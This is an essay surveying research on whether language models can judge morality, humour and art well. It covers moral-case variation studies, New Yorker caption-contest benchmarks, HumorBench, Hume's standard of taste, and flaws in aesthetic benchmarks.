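In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied moral cases one feature at a time. In one case, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Each case has up to three variations. One spells out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third makes the victims members of your family.

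Each of the 22 models answered every version 60 times, with the wording and the order of the options varied so that quirks of format would average out. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about the original cases shifted about as much as lenient ones.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the cases. Their judgements also shifted, by about 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefits were explicit. Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the original cases and an older model, OpenHermes, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three variations. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only 20 cases, but they illustrate why matching people's labels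 on a fixed set of cases can't establish sensitivity.

The experiment measures how much models shift, and whether they shift as people do, but not which shifts are correct. The vivid version of the hostage case adds no suffering, so perhaps a good judge would give the same answer to both versions. But she might also realise from the description that she had underestimated how bad the hostages' situation was. And while many people think we may do more for our families than for strangers, a strict utilitarian would say that it makes no difference whose family the hostages belong to.

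Adding irrelevant details is a more useful test. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues which found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. For example, Ted's grief for a dog that died years ago has no bearing on whether he may break his promise to Ed. A model that changes its verdict when someone mentions the dog is making a mistake on almost any moral theory. Researchers can identify this mistake without knowing whether Ted may break his promise, because they only need to know that the dog is irrelevant, which is much easier to judge.

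### From performance to competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), a *Nature* paper by Julia Haas, Joshua May and others, distinguishes moral competence from mere performance. Haas and colleagues think competence, which requires responding to what is morally relevant, is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for instance if a hospital used it to help allocate organs. Most of the tests above measure performance. Snoswell and colleagues similarly complain that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements.

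According to UAB Reporter, the first kind of test that the roadmap proposes uses questions that models haven't seen before, designed so that a familiar answer will be wrong. One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination and strange family relationships. A model that had only learned to condemn anything resembling incest might condemn such a case even if nobody in it did anything wrong. Kilov and colleagues' unpublished cases partly serve this purpose, though they weren't designed to make familiar answers wrong.

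The second kind of test checks whether a model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question in another form. In research cited in the roadmap, models gave substantially different answers, and sometimes opposite ones, depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, who reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. Those models are very old, so current ones may be more consistent. But if a model fails such a test, its verdicts aren't safe, however often it judges the original wording correctly.

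The third kind changes many features of a case, some morally relevant and some not, and checks which of them affect the verdict. For Ted, the relevant changes might include Ed releasing him from his promise, or Belinda needing help to escape from a fire. The irrelevant ones might include moving the case to another day of the week or changing the crop that Ed is harvesting. Researchers could then report two scores: how often the model's verdict changes when it should, and how often it stays the same when it should. They need both, because a program that always answers "wrong" would get a perfect score for staying the same and zero for changing. One that tossed a coin would get about 50% for each.

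May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about moral reasoning, which they consider essential to competence, but they agree that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. The newest models in their study, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their developers' latest, so neither view rests on tests of the strongest models now available.

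The roadmap suggests that dealing with moral differences between cultures may require an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. But philosophers within one culture disagree too. If Belinda were Ted's daughter, many people would think this gave him a further reason to help her, while a strict utilitarian would think it irrelevant. Test designers have to take a side or leave the case out. If they leave out every case like this, they will only find out how models do on questions that people already agree about.

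## Judging what is funny

People expect to disagree about jokes, so researchers who test a model's judgement of humour can't restrict themselves to cases that everyone agrees about. They have to choose whose laughter counts. They also have to choose which ability to measure, because at least three are easy to confuse:

- *Getting a joke* is understanding how it works. A reader gets the cow caption when she connects the size of the mugs with the amount of milk they would take.
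- *Predicting who will laugh* is knowing how a particular audience will respond.
- *Judging that a joke merits amusement* is holding that amusement would be a fitting response, whether or not anybody is amused.

A theatre manager may know that the audience always laughs loudly when a comedian mentions a certain mayor, without knowing why. Someone learning English may understand a pun once a friend explains it, but be unable to tell whether native speakers would laugh or groan. A critic may correctly predict that a crowd will love a routine she considers stale.

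### Is a resolved incongruity enough?

Researchers who build humour systems often rely on *incongruity-resolution theory*. As *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* summarises it, a joke violates our expectations and then lets us reinterpret the situation so that it makes sense. One cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat next to an annoyed man, with the caption "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The amoeba is the incongruity, and the caption resolves it by treating the amoeba as an inconsiderate passenger.

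If funniness were just resolved incongruity, a machine could detect it without knowing anything about amusement. But some resolved incongruities aren't funny. The solution to a detective story violates our expectations and then makes sense of the clues, and so does a doctor's discovery that a rash comes from the patient's new watch strap. Defenders of the theory can add that we have to enjoy the incongruity for its own sake, but that may be much the same as being amused by it.

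The theory also doesn't explain why one resolution is funnier than another. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tests, includes an example in which two people are drinking wine in a restaurant and one is wearing a suit of armour. The ten possible captions include "Sorry. It's laundry day" and "So that's your best suit?", which both make some sense of the armour. But readers had rated only "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged" in the top ten. The other nine had ranked around 1,000th. A program that checked only for a resolved incongruity would probably accept most of them.

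Votes on jokes also suggest that the theory is incomplete. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models score jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes on many criteria. Misdirection followed by a reveal, which is close to a resolved incongruity, was one of the two best predictors of readers' votes. Given one popular and one unpopular joke, this criterion would identify the popular one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Resolved incongruity therefore seems to be rather weak evidence of funniness.

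### How the caption contest becomes a test

*The New Yorker*'s caption contest produces two records of what people found funny: the editors' choice of three finalists, and ratings from visitors to a voting page, who rate captions as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers send in over 6,000 captions a week. That is too many for each voter to read, so a program chooses which captions to show and shows promising ones more often. A caption may receive anywhere from a few dozen ratings to a few thousand. The ratings produce a ranking of all the captions for each cartoon.

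Researchers turn the ranking into a test by pairing a caption from near the top with one from much lower down and asking a model which is funnier. They count the higher-ranked caption as the right answer. They can make the test harder by choosing captions whose ranks are closer together. Other tests use pairs built from the finalists, so the editors' taste also affects what counts as the right answer.

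Zhou and colleagues ask models to pick the funnier caption, which sounds like a request for a judgement, but a model gets a point only if it picks the caption that the voters preferred. A model with better taste than the voters would therefore lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

### Getting the joke

Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, avoid this problem by testing only comprehension. Their test, HumorBench, contains about 300 captioned cartoons, described in words. For each cartoon, the researchers wrote one to three short statements of what a reader has to notice, 499 in total. In one cartoon, a man in a suit tells an audience of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A good explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word is also meant literally here.

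The model explains the joke in its own words, and GPT-4o checks whether the explanation covers each statement. In a sample of 300 verdicts, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 92% of the time. It was somewhat lenient, so the scores are probably a little too high. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 87.5%, and several other leading models of the time scored about 80%.

Narad and colleagues also picked out the 100 statements that models had most often missed. On these, o3 scored about 60%, a result that partly reflects how the statements were chosen. In one cartoon, an upset elf sits at a laptop and says of a message, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." None of the models identified Santa as a boss making advances to an employee.

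Training in mathematics and science seems to help models get jokes. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason through problems step by step, and it scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for V3, a model of the same size and design without that training. Two models whose reasoning training used only technical problems also did better than the models they started from. This makes sense if getting a joke partly involves trying out connections until one fits.

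But a model could score 100% on HumorBench without being able to distinguish good jokes from bad ones. People can explain terrible jokes, and Narad and colleagues deliberately left opinions about funniness out of the benchmark's statements.

### Predicting the voters

Early results on choosing between two captions were modest. Kazemi and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2024, was right about 70% of the time.

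Kazemi and colleagues made the task harder by giving models ten captions instead of two. One came from the voters' top ten and the others had ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-4o scored 23%, DeepSeek R1 20%, o3-mini 16% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 11%.

These scores look terrible next to 70%, but most of the drop comes from the number of options. Suppose a model prefers the top caption to any one of its rivals 70% of the time, and its choices follow the same formula that preference training uses. Its chance of choosing the top caption from all ten is then:

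P(top caption) = (0.7 / 0.3) / (0.7 / 0.3 + 9) ≈ 0.21

So GPT-4o's 23% is about what we would expect from a model that gets 70% of pairs right. By the same calculation, a person who got 78% of pairs right would choose correctly from ten only about 28% of the time.

Some of the models' mistakes may also be due to the descriptions. Kazemi and colleagues gave the models no drawings, only descriptions that GPT-4o had written. Zhou and colleagues checked 379 GPT-4o descriptions from the same collection and found mistakes in 23.5% of them. One cartoon shows two snakes meeting while one swallows something like a calf, but GPT-4o described a turtle facing a snake, which would make it hard for even a professional cartoonist to choose the best caption.

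To find out what models were missing, Zhou and colleagues corrected the descriptions, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs from 70% to 73%. Accuracy rose to 76% when they also added explanations of both captions by another OpenAI model, o1-preview. A humour expert thought over 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. Better comprehension therefore improved accuracy by only a few points.

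Next, the team told models to imagine being a particular person, such as a lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York reading *The New Yorker*. Of the nine personas tried with GPT-4o, the lawyer worked best, raising its score on 200 pairs from 73.5% to 76.5%. That six-pair difference could easily be chance. Telling GPT-4o to imagine being Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the contest's creator, made no difference.

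Finally, they trained GPT-4o further on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons. They tested it on 100 other cartoons and compared it with five experts, including Mankoff and other cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected to the contest.

| Judge | Top ten against about 1,000th | 30th–39th against 300th–309th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without tuning | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o tuned on voters' rankings | 79.4% | 59.7% |
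| The same, with explanations of the captions | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The tuned model did better than the average expert but scored three points lower than the best expert, Mankoff, who got 85.3%. That gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error on Mankoff's score alone is 2.9 points. The paper incorrectly states in one caption that the model beat the best expert.

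The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The experts' wider pairs always included the top caption, which may have made them a little easier than the model's. But the experts saw only the drawing and the captions, while the model also had o1-preview's explanations. GPT-4o had explanations before tuning too, so its rise from 67.3% to 82.4% came from learning the voters' preferences rather than from the explanations.

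### Teaching a model to resolve incongruities

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, published in April 2026, takes a different approach. Instead of just telling a model which captions won, the researchers tried to teach it how professional caption writers think. They trained open models in three stages:

1. The model read discussions by caption writers, editorial analyses and guides to writing captions.
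2. It learned from worked examples that identified what was strange in a drawing and compared how well different captions made sense of it.
3. It answered questions and received rewards for choosing the preferred caption, basing its reasoning on the drawing, and writing about the joke in a suitable style.

The researchers tested their largest model on pairs built from finalists' captions and on Zhou and colleagues' two kinds of voter-ranked pairs:

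| Judge | Finalist pairs | Top ten against about 1,000th | 30th–39th against 300th–309th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model before training | 55.58% | 53.71% | 50.29% |
| Largest model after training | 76.10% | 62.57% | 50.86% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.85% | 69.05% | 54.57% |
| 21 non-experts | 65.61% | 54.70% | 52.27% |
| One expert caption writer | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The training raised the model's score on finalist pairs by about 20 points, but on the closer voter-ranked pairs it did no better than chance. o3 was much worse on finalist pairs but better on both kinds of voter-ranked pair. The researchers suggest that experts value originality and craft, while the voters prefer captions with broader appeal. This would explain the expert's scores. However, those scores come from one person and are such round numbers that the expert may have judged only a few pairs.

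The researchers also tried the stages separately on their smallest model. The worked examples of how captions resolve an incongruity did little on their own to help it choose the better caption. Its accuracy rose only from 55.06% to 56.88% on finalist pairs and fell slightly on the wider voter-ranked pairs. With all three stages, it reached 64.42% on finalist pairs.

o3's results illustrate the gap between comprehension and prediction. It covered 87.5% of what Narad and colleagues thought a reader should notice, but it was right about the closer pairs only 54.57% of the time. These are results for particular older models. GPT-4o and o3 are no longer among the leading systems, and today's models might do considerably better without special training.

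### Learning what is funny or learning one audience

Zhou and colleagues tested their tuned model on new cartoons, so it can't simply have memorised the voters' choices. It may have learned what is funny, or only what *New Yorker* voters like.

The experts' answers suggest that taste matters a great deal on the closer pairs. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 68% of these pairs, while the average expert agreed with the voters on only 62%. On about a third of these pairs, most of the experts preferred the caption that the voters had ranked roughly 270 places lower. The 21 non-experts in the later study hardly agreed with the voters, even on the wider pairs. This would be surprising if the voters' ranking measured how funny the captions are to people in general.

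On the wider pairs, though, the experts' majority vote matched the voters 84% of the time. The model's training included many such pairs, so some of what it learned is probably not specific to the voters. Most English readers would presumably agree that some captions are very bad.

Zhou and colleagues describe the tuning as alignment with a particular audience. They think that GPT-4o failed at first because its taste didn't match the voters', and that describing the audience wasn't enough to correct this. If they are right, the tuned model is a reliable guide only for readers who share the voters' sense of humour.

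One could test this by tuning a model on one audience and trying it on another. If a model tuned on *New Yorker* votes also became much better at predicting what amuses teenagers in Glasgow, it would probably have learned something general about humour. If its predictions for the teenagers didn't improve, it would have learned what the magazine's audience finds funny. The pairs on which the experts and the voters disagree would be especially useful, because a model can't match both.

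A test with one right answer is a poor measure of how well a model predicts what individuals find funny. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform that simulates survey respondents by giving a language model a backstory, uses the caption contest as one of its tests. In the example given, the winning caption was "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today," and the losing one was "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center." If a simulated nurse prefers the trauma-centre caption, the test marks her answer as wrong, even if a real nurse with her history would prefer it too.

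Spangher and colleagues, whose study appeared in October 2026, approach the question with far more data. They collected 76 million votes on 384,000 jokes and compared two ways of predicting the votes. One model learned directly from the jokes and votes. The other saw only scores on criteria that the researchers could state in words, such as misdirection. They then calculated how much of the first model's advantage over guessing the second could match:

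share = (accuracy from criteria − 0.5) / (accuracy from direct training − 0.5)

Accuracy here means how often a model ranks a popular joke above an unpopular one. For example, if direct training gave 0.70 and the criteria gave 0.67, subtracting the 0.50 expected by chance from each would make the share 0.17 / 0.20, or 85%. Spangher and colleagues found roughly that share for r/Jokes, compared with 57% for readers' votes on short stories. They had expected humour to be one of the hardest subjects to put into words.

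This is only tentative evidence that funniness is a fairly definite property which a machine could learn to recognise from a description, because the best single criterion was how likely people were to share the joke. A language model that scores jokes on this criterion is predicting an audience's reaction, so the criterion describes the joke's popularity more than anything in the joke that makes it funny. Criteria simple enough for an ordinary program to check accounted for only about a third of what the stated criteria could predict, the lowest proportion of the seven fields studied.

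Spangher and colleagues tried to remove influences unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a text. Removing them makes it more likely that a model has learned the audience's taste in jokes, but it can't show whether that taste is good.

### Wrong to laugh at, but still funny

Suppose someone at a party does a cruel and brilliantly accurate impression of a guest's stammer. Another guest says, "That's not funny." She may mean that nobody should laugh, and she may be right about that. But D'Arms and Jacobson argue that it doesn't follow that the impression isn't funny. They call this inference the *moralistic fallacy*:

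It would be wrong to be amused by x. Therefore, x is not funny.

On their view, the cruelty is a reason not to laugh at the impression, but it is the wrong kind of reason to show that amusement doesn't fit it.

The philosophers Andrew Jordan and Stephanie Patridge reply that the inference is not always a fallacy, because moral considerations can sometimes bear on whether amusement is fitting. This could happen when a joke works only if the audience regards some group of people as stupid. Someone who sees that this attitude is contemptible may find nothing funny in the joke, just as the cow caption would not be funny if the mugs were an ordinary size. The feature that makes the joke morally bad would then also make it fail as a joke.

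D'Arms and Jacobson could answer that an audience can find a joke funny without believing the stereotype behind it, just as it can laugh at a joke about a talking shark without believing that sharks talk. If a decent person isn't amused, that may be because her indignation has stopped her from being amused. This seems right about some jokes, but pretending that sharks can talk is easier than pretending to despise one's neighbours, and pretending to despise them may not be entirely innocent. The reply is therefore more plausible for jokes that depend on contempt than for the impression, which is funny because it is accurate.

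### How safety training could affect a model's verdicts

Companies train chatbots to avoid offensive jokes. A chatbot trained this way might still classify an offensive joke as funny but decline to tell it, as a tactful person would. Or it might start to rate such jokes as less funny because they are offensive, which is the inference that D'Arms and Jacobson criticise.

To find out, researchers could take a model from before and after its safety training and ask both versions to rate the same offensive and clean jokes. Let O be the average rating of the offensive jokes and C the average rating of the clean ones. The effect of the training on offensive jokes in particular is then:

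D = (O after − O before) − (C after − C before)

If ratings of the offensive jokes fall from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale and ratings of the clean ones fall from 6 to 5.5, D is −1.5. If D is close to zero but the model now refuses to tell the offensive jokes, the training has changed what the model will say but not how funny it rates the jokes.

A negative result for D might arise because the earlier version overrated offensive jokes, so researchers would need to compare both versions' ratings with people's. It might also arise because a high rating can sound like approval, which the training discourages. To check for this, researchers could separately ask the model which jokes a particular audience laughed at. If it correctly predicts that the audience preferred an offensive joke but still rates that joke as less funny, it can still predict laughter and only its verdict has changed.

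The model might also rate offensive jokes lower because it doesn't understand them. HumorBench provides some evidence against this. Narad and colleagues had o3 sort their statements by type, and it classified 25.7% of all statements as involving toxic or shocking humour, compared with 26.6% of those that models most often missed. But cartoons from *The New Yorker* and a commercial cartoon library are probably much milder than the jokes that safety training is meant to prevent, and the figures concern only comprehension.

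Jordan and Patridge's reply complicates the test further, because if contempt can make a joke less funny, a lower rating for a contemptuous joke might be an improvement. Researchers can avoid taking sides by keeping the joke the same and changing only the occasion. A harmless joke about coffins may be fine in a pub but cruel at a funeral. Laughing there would be wrong, but the joke doesn't depend on contempt for anyone. If a model rates it as less funny at the funeral, it is probably treating a reason not to laugh as a reason to think the joke is less funny.

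## Judging art and beauty

People rarely defend their taste in captions, but they do defend their judgements of poems and paintings, and treat some judges as better than others. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume tried to explain how they could be right to do both if beauty is a matter of feeling.

David Hume starts from the view that nobody's feelings can be mistaken, because a feeling makes no claim about the object. Yet he thinks that treating the minor poet John Ogilby as John Milton's equal is as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as a mountain. He reconciles these views by arguing that human nature makes certain qualities in objects pleasing to us, but most people are poorly placed to feel their effect, as a man with a fever is a poor judge of flavours.

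### The five marks of a true judge

Hume's true judge of art has five marks:

- *Delicacy:* she notices small qualities even when they are mixed with many others.
- *Practice:* she has long experience of the art, and reads or looks at the work itself more than once, because first impressions tend to be hurried and confused.
- *Comparison:* she knows works of very different quality. Someone who has seen only crude paintings may greatly admire their bright colours.
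- *Freedom from prejudice:* she ignores any friendship or rivalry with the artist, and adopts the point of view of the audience the artist had in mind.
- *Good sense:* she understands how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose.

Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of such judges. He admits that they are rare and doesn't expect them to agree about everything. A man may like Ovid's love poems best at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty without making a mistake at any age.

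### The key in the cask

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a cask. Both judge it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key confirms the tasters' discrimination without relying on anyone's opinion, since even people who tasted nothing unusual can see it. It also shows that each man missed what the other noticed, which is one reason to want a joint verdict.

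But the key doesn't show that the wine was good, as both men said, or that a hint of leather made it worse. A laboratory instrument could detect the iron but not determine whether drinkers should mind it. Similarly, a program that identifies every wrong note in a recording might be unable to tell a moving performance from a dull one.

Hume thinks that critics can find something like the key for poetry. They can observe which qualities please readers when those qualities are strong and obvious, and state the results as rules of art. If a critic accepts such a rule because it fits the poems he likes, and someone then shows him the same quality in a poem he did not enjoy, Hume thinks the critic has to admit that he missed something. But if something that a rule counts as a fault turns out to please, Hume concludes that the rule was wrong.

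### Is the standard circular?

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, discusses a common objection to Hume, which the philosopher Peter Kivy set out in three steps:

1. Good works of art are those that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are those with the five marks.
3. Critics with the five marks are those who approve good works of art.

If this is right, nobody can tell whether a critic or an AI model has good taste without already knowing which works are good.

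Kivy replied that we can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice without knowing which art is good. For example, we can check whether someone reasons well about other subjects or favours her friends. He thought that only practice and comparison depended on prior knowledge of good art. Windsor argues that delicacy depends on it too. A judge of music has to hear two notes as an octave, which takes imagination as well as sharp ears, and then respond with the right feeling. Nothing could confirm that her feeling was right in the way that finding a key in the cask confirmed what Hume's wine tasters had said.

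The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand suggested that the verdicts of true judges might make things beautiful even if we can't identify the judges. Windsor objects that we would then have no reason to believe that a standard exists.

Windsor's own solution relies on the *test of time*. Hume observed that Homer had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased Paris and London, despite great changes in religion, government and language. Prejudice or authority may make a bad poet fashionable, but only in some places and for a short time. We can therefore use lasting admiration to identify some good works before we know who the true judges are. Critics can derive rules from those works, use the rules to identify who has delicate taste, and then trust those people's judgements of new works.

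This breaks the logical circle, but critics may still have influenced which works lasted. Hume remarks that people with delicate taste sway everyone else, so Homer's fame may partly reflect the opinions of a few critics whom later generations learned to follow. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, counts a work as passing the test only if suitable critics in different periods endorsed it. If "suitable" means having good taste, the test is circular again.

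Robson thinks that failing the test of time shows very little, since some works were lost and critics dismissed others because of the artist's sex, race or class. He also argues that the test is incompatible with a ban on learning about beauty from other people's word, such as the one implied by the acquaintance principle.

A language model's praise for Homer, like its praise for *Irises*, may rest entirely on what people have written about the work, so it is no evidence that the model has taste. The test of time can't be applied to a new poem. To judge one, the model would need something like the five marks of Hume's true critic.

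### How a model compares

A language model may seem to fit Hume's description of a good critic better than any human does. It has learned from more books than anyone could read, it can compare works from different centuries in seconds, and it has no friends or rivals among the poets.

Of Hume's requirements for a good critic, practice looks like the one a language model is most likely to meet, but Hume meant practice at judging, which makes a person's feelings about each part of a work more exact. Pretraining gives a model practice at predicting text, and predicting the next word of a poem counts equally whether the poem is good or bad. A model trained only on text has no practice with paintings, only with what people write about them.

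Comparison is a more convincing case, since the training text includes masterpieces, rubbish and many arguments about which is which. Hume also expected comparison to teach a judge how much praise each work deserves. The models in the study of beauty and bodily sensations did less well at this. They ranked pictures much as people did, but gave them higher ratings than people did.

An experiment on pictures provides some evidence about delicacy and good sense. In *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot*, Jiang and Chen (2025) tested models that accept both images and text and had no special training for the task ("zero-shot"). The pictures came from ten programs that redraw an image in a requested style. The researchers could therefore compare many versions of the same subject in the same style, and the models were unlikely to have memorised anyone's opinion of the results.

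Eighteen people with a general knowledge of fine art looked at pairs of these pictures and chose the better one, making 80,000 judgements. Jiang and Chen discarded about 20% of the judgements because the participants were almost evenly divided, and another 15% because too many preferences went in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They turned the rest into rankings and correlated these with the models' rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated.

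They first asked each model to choose directly, then to think step by step, and finally to follow a guided method called ArtCoT. In ArtCoT, the model first describes the subject, the requested style and both pictures. It then evaluates the pictures as an art critic would, considering technique, style and emotional effect, before it chooses. The researchers also tested three older kinds of scoring program trained on people's preferences among pictures.

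| Judge | Correlation with experts on the ten programs | Correlation with experts on pictures for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, guided | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.51 | 0.35 |
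| Gemini 1.5 Flash, step by step | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, guided | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| PickScore (preference scorer) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| HPSv2 (preference scorer) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Aesthetics Predictor (preference scorer) | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The guided method helped every model, whereas plain step-by-step reasoning made agreement with the experts worse on average. Jiang and Chen think this is because models tend to invent feelings and interpretations, for example by writing that a picture "feels" a certain way without pointing to anything in it. Subjective words made up 17% to 21% of the models' step-by-step reasoning but only 5% to 7% of their guided reasoning. The length of the guided answers doesn't explain their success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning was as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guided reasoning, about 580 words, but its ranking of the ten programs correlated with the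 experts' at only 0.15.

When the models wrote less about feelings, they agreed more with experts, presumably because the feelings they described weren't responses to the pictures. This is a strange result from Hume's point of view, because he thinks a critic's verdict *is* her feeling, and that reasoning only prepares her to have the right one.

The guided method's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 when the researchers halved the resolution of the images, and to 0.50 at a quarter of the resolution. The method therefore depended on fine details such as brushstrokes, which suggests some of the delicacy Hume looked for in a judge. When the researchers withheld the original picture and the description of the style, the correlation fell to 0.48. This also fits Hume's view, since he thought a judge with good sense has to know what a work is for.

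These models are old, and a ranking of only ten programs can change a lot if two or three of them swap places. Discarding a third of the judgements also removed many cases where the experts may have had different but equally good taste, so the correlations don't show how models handle them.

A planted flaw would be a closer equivalent of the key. A tester could replace one line of an unpublished poem with a clumsier one and ask the model which line doesn't belong. She would know the answer without consulting anyone, because she made the change. As with the wine, though, this would test only whether the model notices the line. She would still have to defend her view that the new line is worse.

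### The name on the story

A model can learn prejudices from its training text. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, tested this with three Italian children's stories that ChatGPT had written in the manner of Roald Dahl. They gave four models identical texts but named the author as a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label, which produced 3,600 questionnaires.

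| Average rating | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Boring (1–7) | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Could win a literary prize (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The lower prize ratings may be accurate predictions rather than prejudice. Rospocher and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought less of a work when they believed an AI had made it, and prize juries might do the same. The lower beauty ratings are harder to justify, because the sentences were identical. The models were reproducing a common human attitude to machine-made stories, even for stories that a machine had written.

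The label had little effect on the yes-or-no questions about what was in the stories. The models reported violence in 33.0% of answers about "human" stories and 30.7% of answers about "AI" stories. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that such questions leave less room for subjective judgement. So a model could describe a story in much the same way under both labels and still rate its quality differently.

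All four models were small or are now out of date, and the three stories were of one kind, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown. Removing the author's name is an easy precaution, much like orchestras auditioning players behind a screen, but it improves judgements only if the author's identity is irrelevant to the value of the work.

### Whether taste has a history

Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, give a reason to doubt that how a work was made is always irrelevant to judging it. They argue that art historians and critics developed the way people interpret art in museums over time, that it served particular social purposes, and that it is not an innate human faculty. We treat a painting as evidence of the circumstances of its making and as an expression of something universal about being human.

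Hullman and colleagues discuss how people judge AI's output, not how AI judges art. In one of their examples, ChatGPT explained, in the voice of the writer Douglas Hofstadter, why he had written his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found the text vague and pompous, and said his real reasons were different. The text also had no connection to the life it claimed to describe, which matters if we read such texts as reports of someone's experience. Likewise, a diary of grief seems to lose something if we learn that nobody died, even though the words are the same. A model that rates the diary lower after learning this may be responding to something that matters.

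Hume could accept part of this, since he asks critics to adopt the point of view of the original audience, which takes historical knowledge. Models have a great deal of that knowledge. But Hume also thinks the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, so wider experience and fewer distractions should bring a judge closer to the standard. If ways of interpreting art are products of history, a model can learn the conventions of many periods from wider reading, but not which convention to use. Hullman and colleagues add that new forms of art have often changed how people interpret art. A model trained before such a change might dismiss the new work for breaking the old conventions, as human critics often have.

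Homer's long success supports Hume, because readers with very different conventions have admired him. However, Robson notes that critics sometimes praise the same work only because they interpret it in radically different ways. Hume's view also fits some arts better than others. Someone could learn to judge wine largely by tasting a lot of it, but nobody would learn to appreciate Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal, by examining a lot of urinals.

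### Three faults in a test of taste

Even researchers who accept experts' verdicts as the standard can have trouble measuring whether a model matches them. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, describe a first attempt by the company Chance AI. The test has 250 pairs of items from four fields: visual art and design, branding, books and technical design. Three experts, told to ignore popularity, chose the better-made item in each pair, and all three agreed on 247 pairs.

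When Wu and colleagues examined their own test, they found three artefacts, which are features of a test that distort its scores:

- *Position:* the better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would score 95.6%.
- *File names:* some names contained words that gave the answer away. A program that looked only for these words scored 91.2%.
- *Difficulty:* all five AI models scored 100% on branding, books and technical design, so the test could not distinguish between them in those fields.

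The researchers easily corrected the position problem by shuffling the order at random, which reduced the share of pairs with the better item first from 91.6% to 49.5% in a sample of 107. They had also shuffled the pairs before testing the models, so the perfect scores don't come from always choosing the first item. They recommend removing the revealing words from the file names, but give no results from doing so.

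The pairs are still too easy, and only harder ones can fix that. On the 80 visual pairs, the models scored between 83.75% and 91.25%. The gap between the best and worst models could be chance, because Wu and colleagues give a margin of error of about eight points for a single field, though they describe this as the one field that separates the models. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, scored 90%, higher than GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

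The experts agree on the easy pairs, much as readers agree that Milton is better than Ogilby. On harder pairs, where the items are closer in quality, the experts will disagree more, and the researchers will have to decide whether the minority is wrong or just has different taste. Wu and colleagues plan to drop any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree. But when three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree unless someone abstains, so this rule would keep every contested pair and treat the dissenting expert as mistaken.

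### True judges or popular liking

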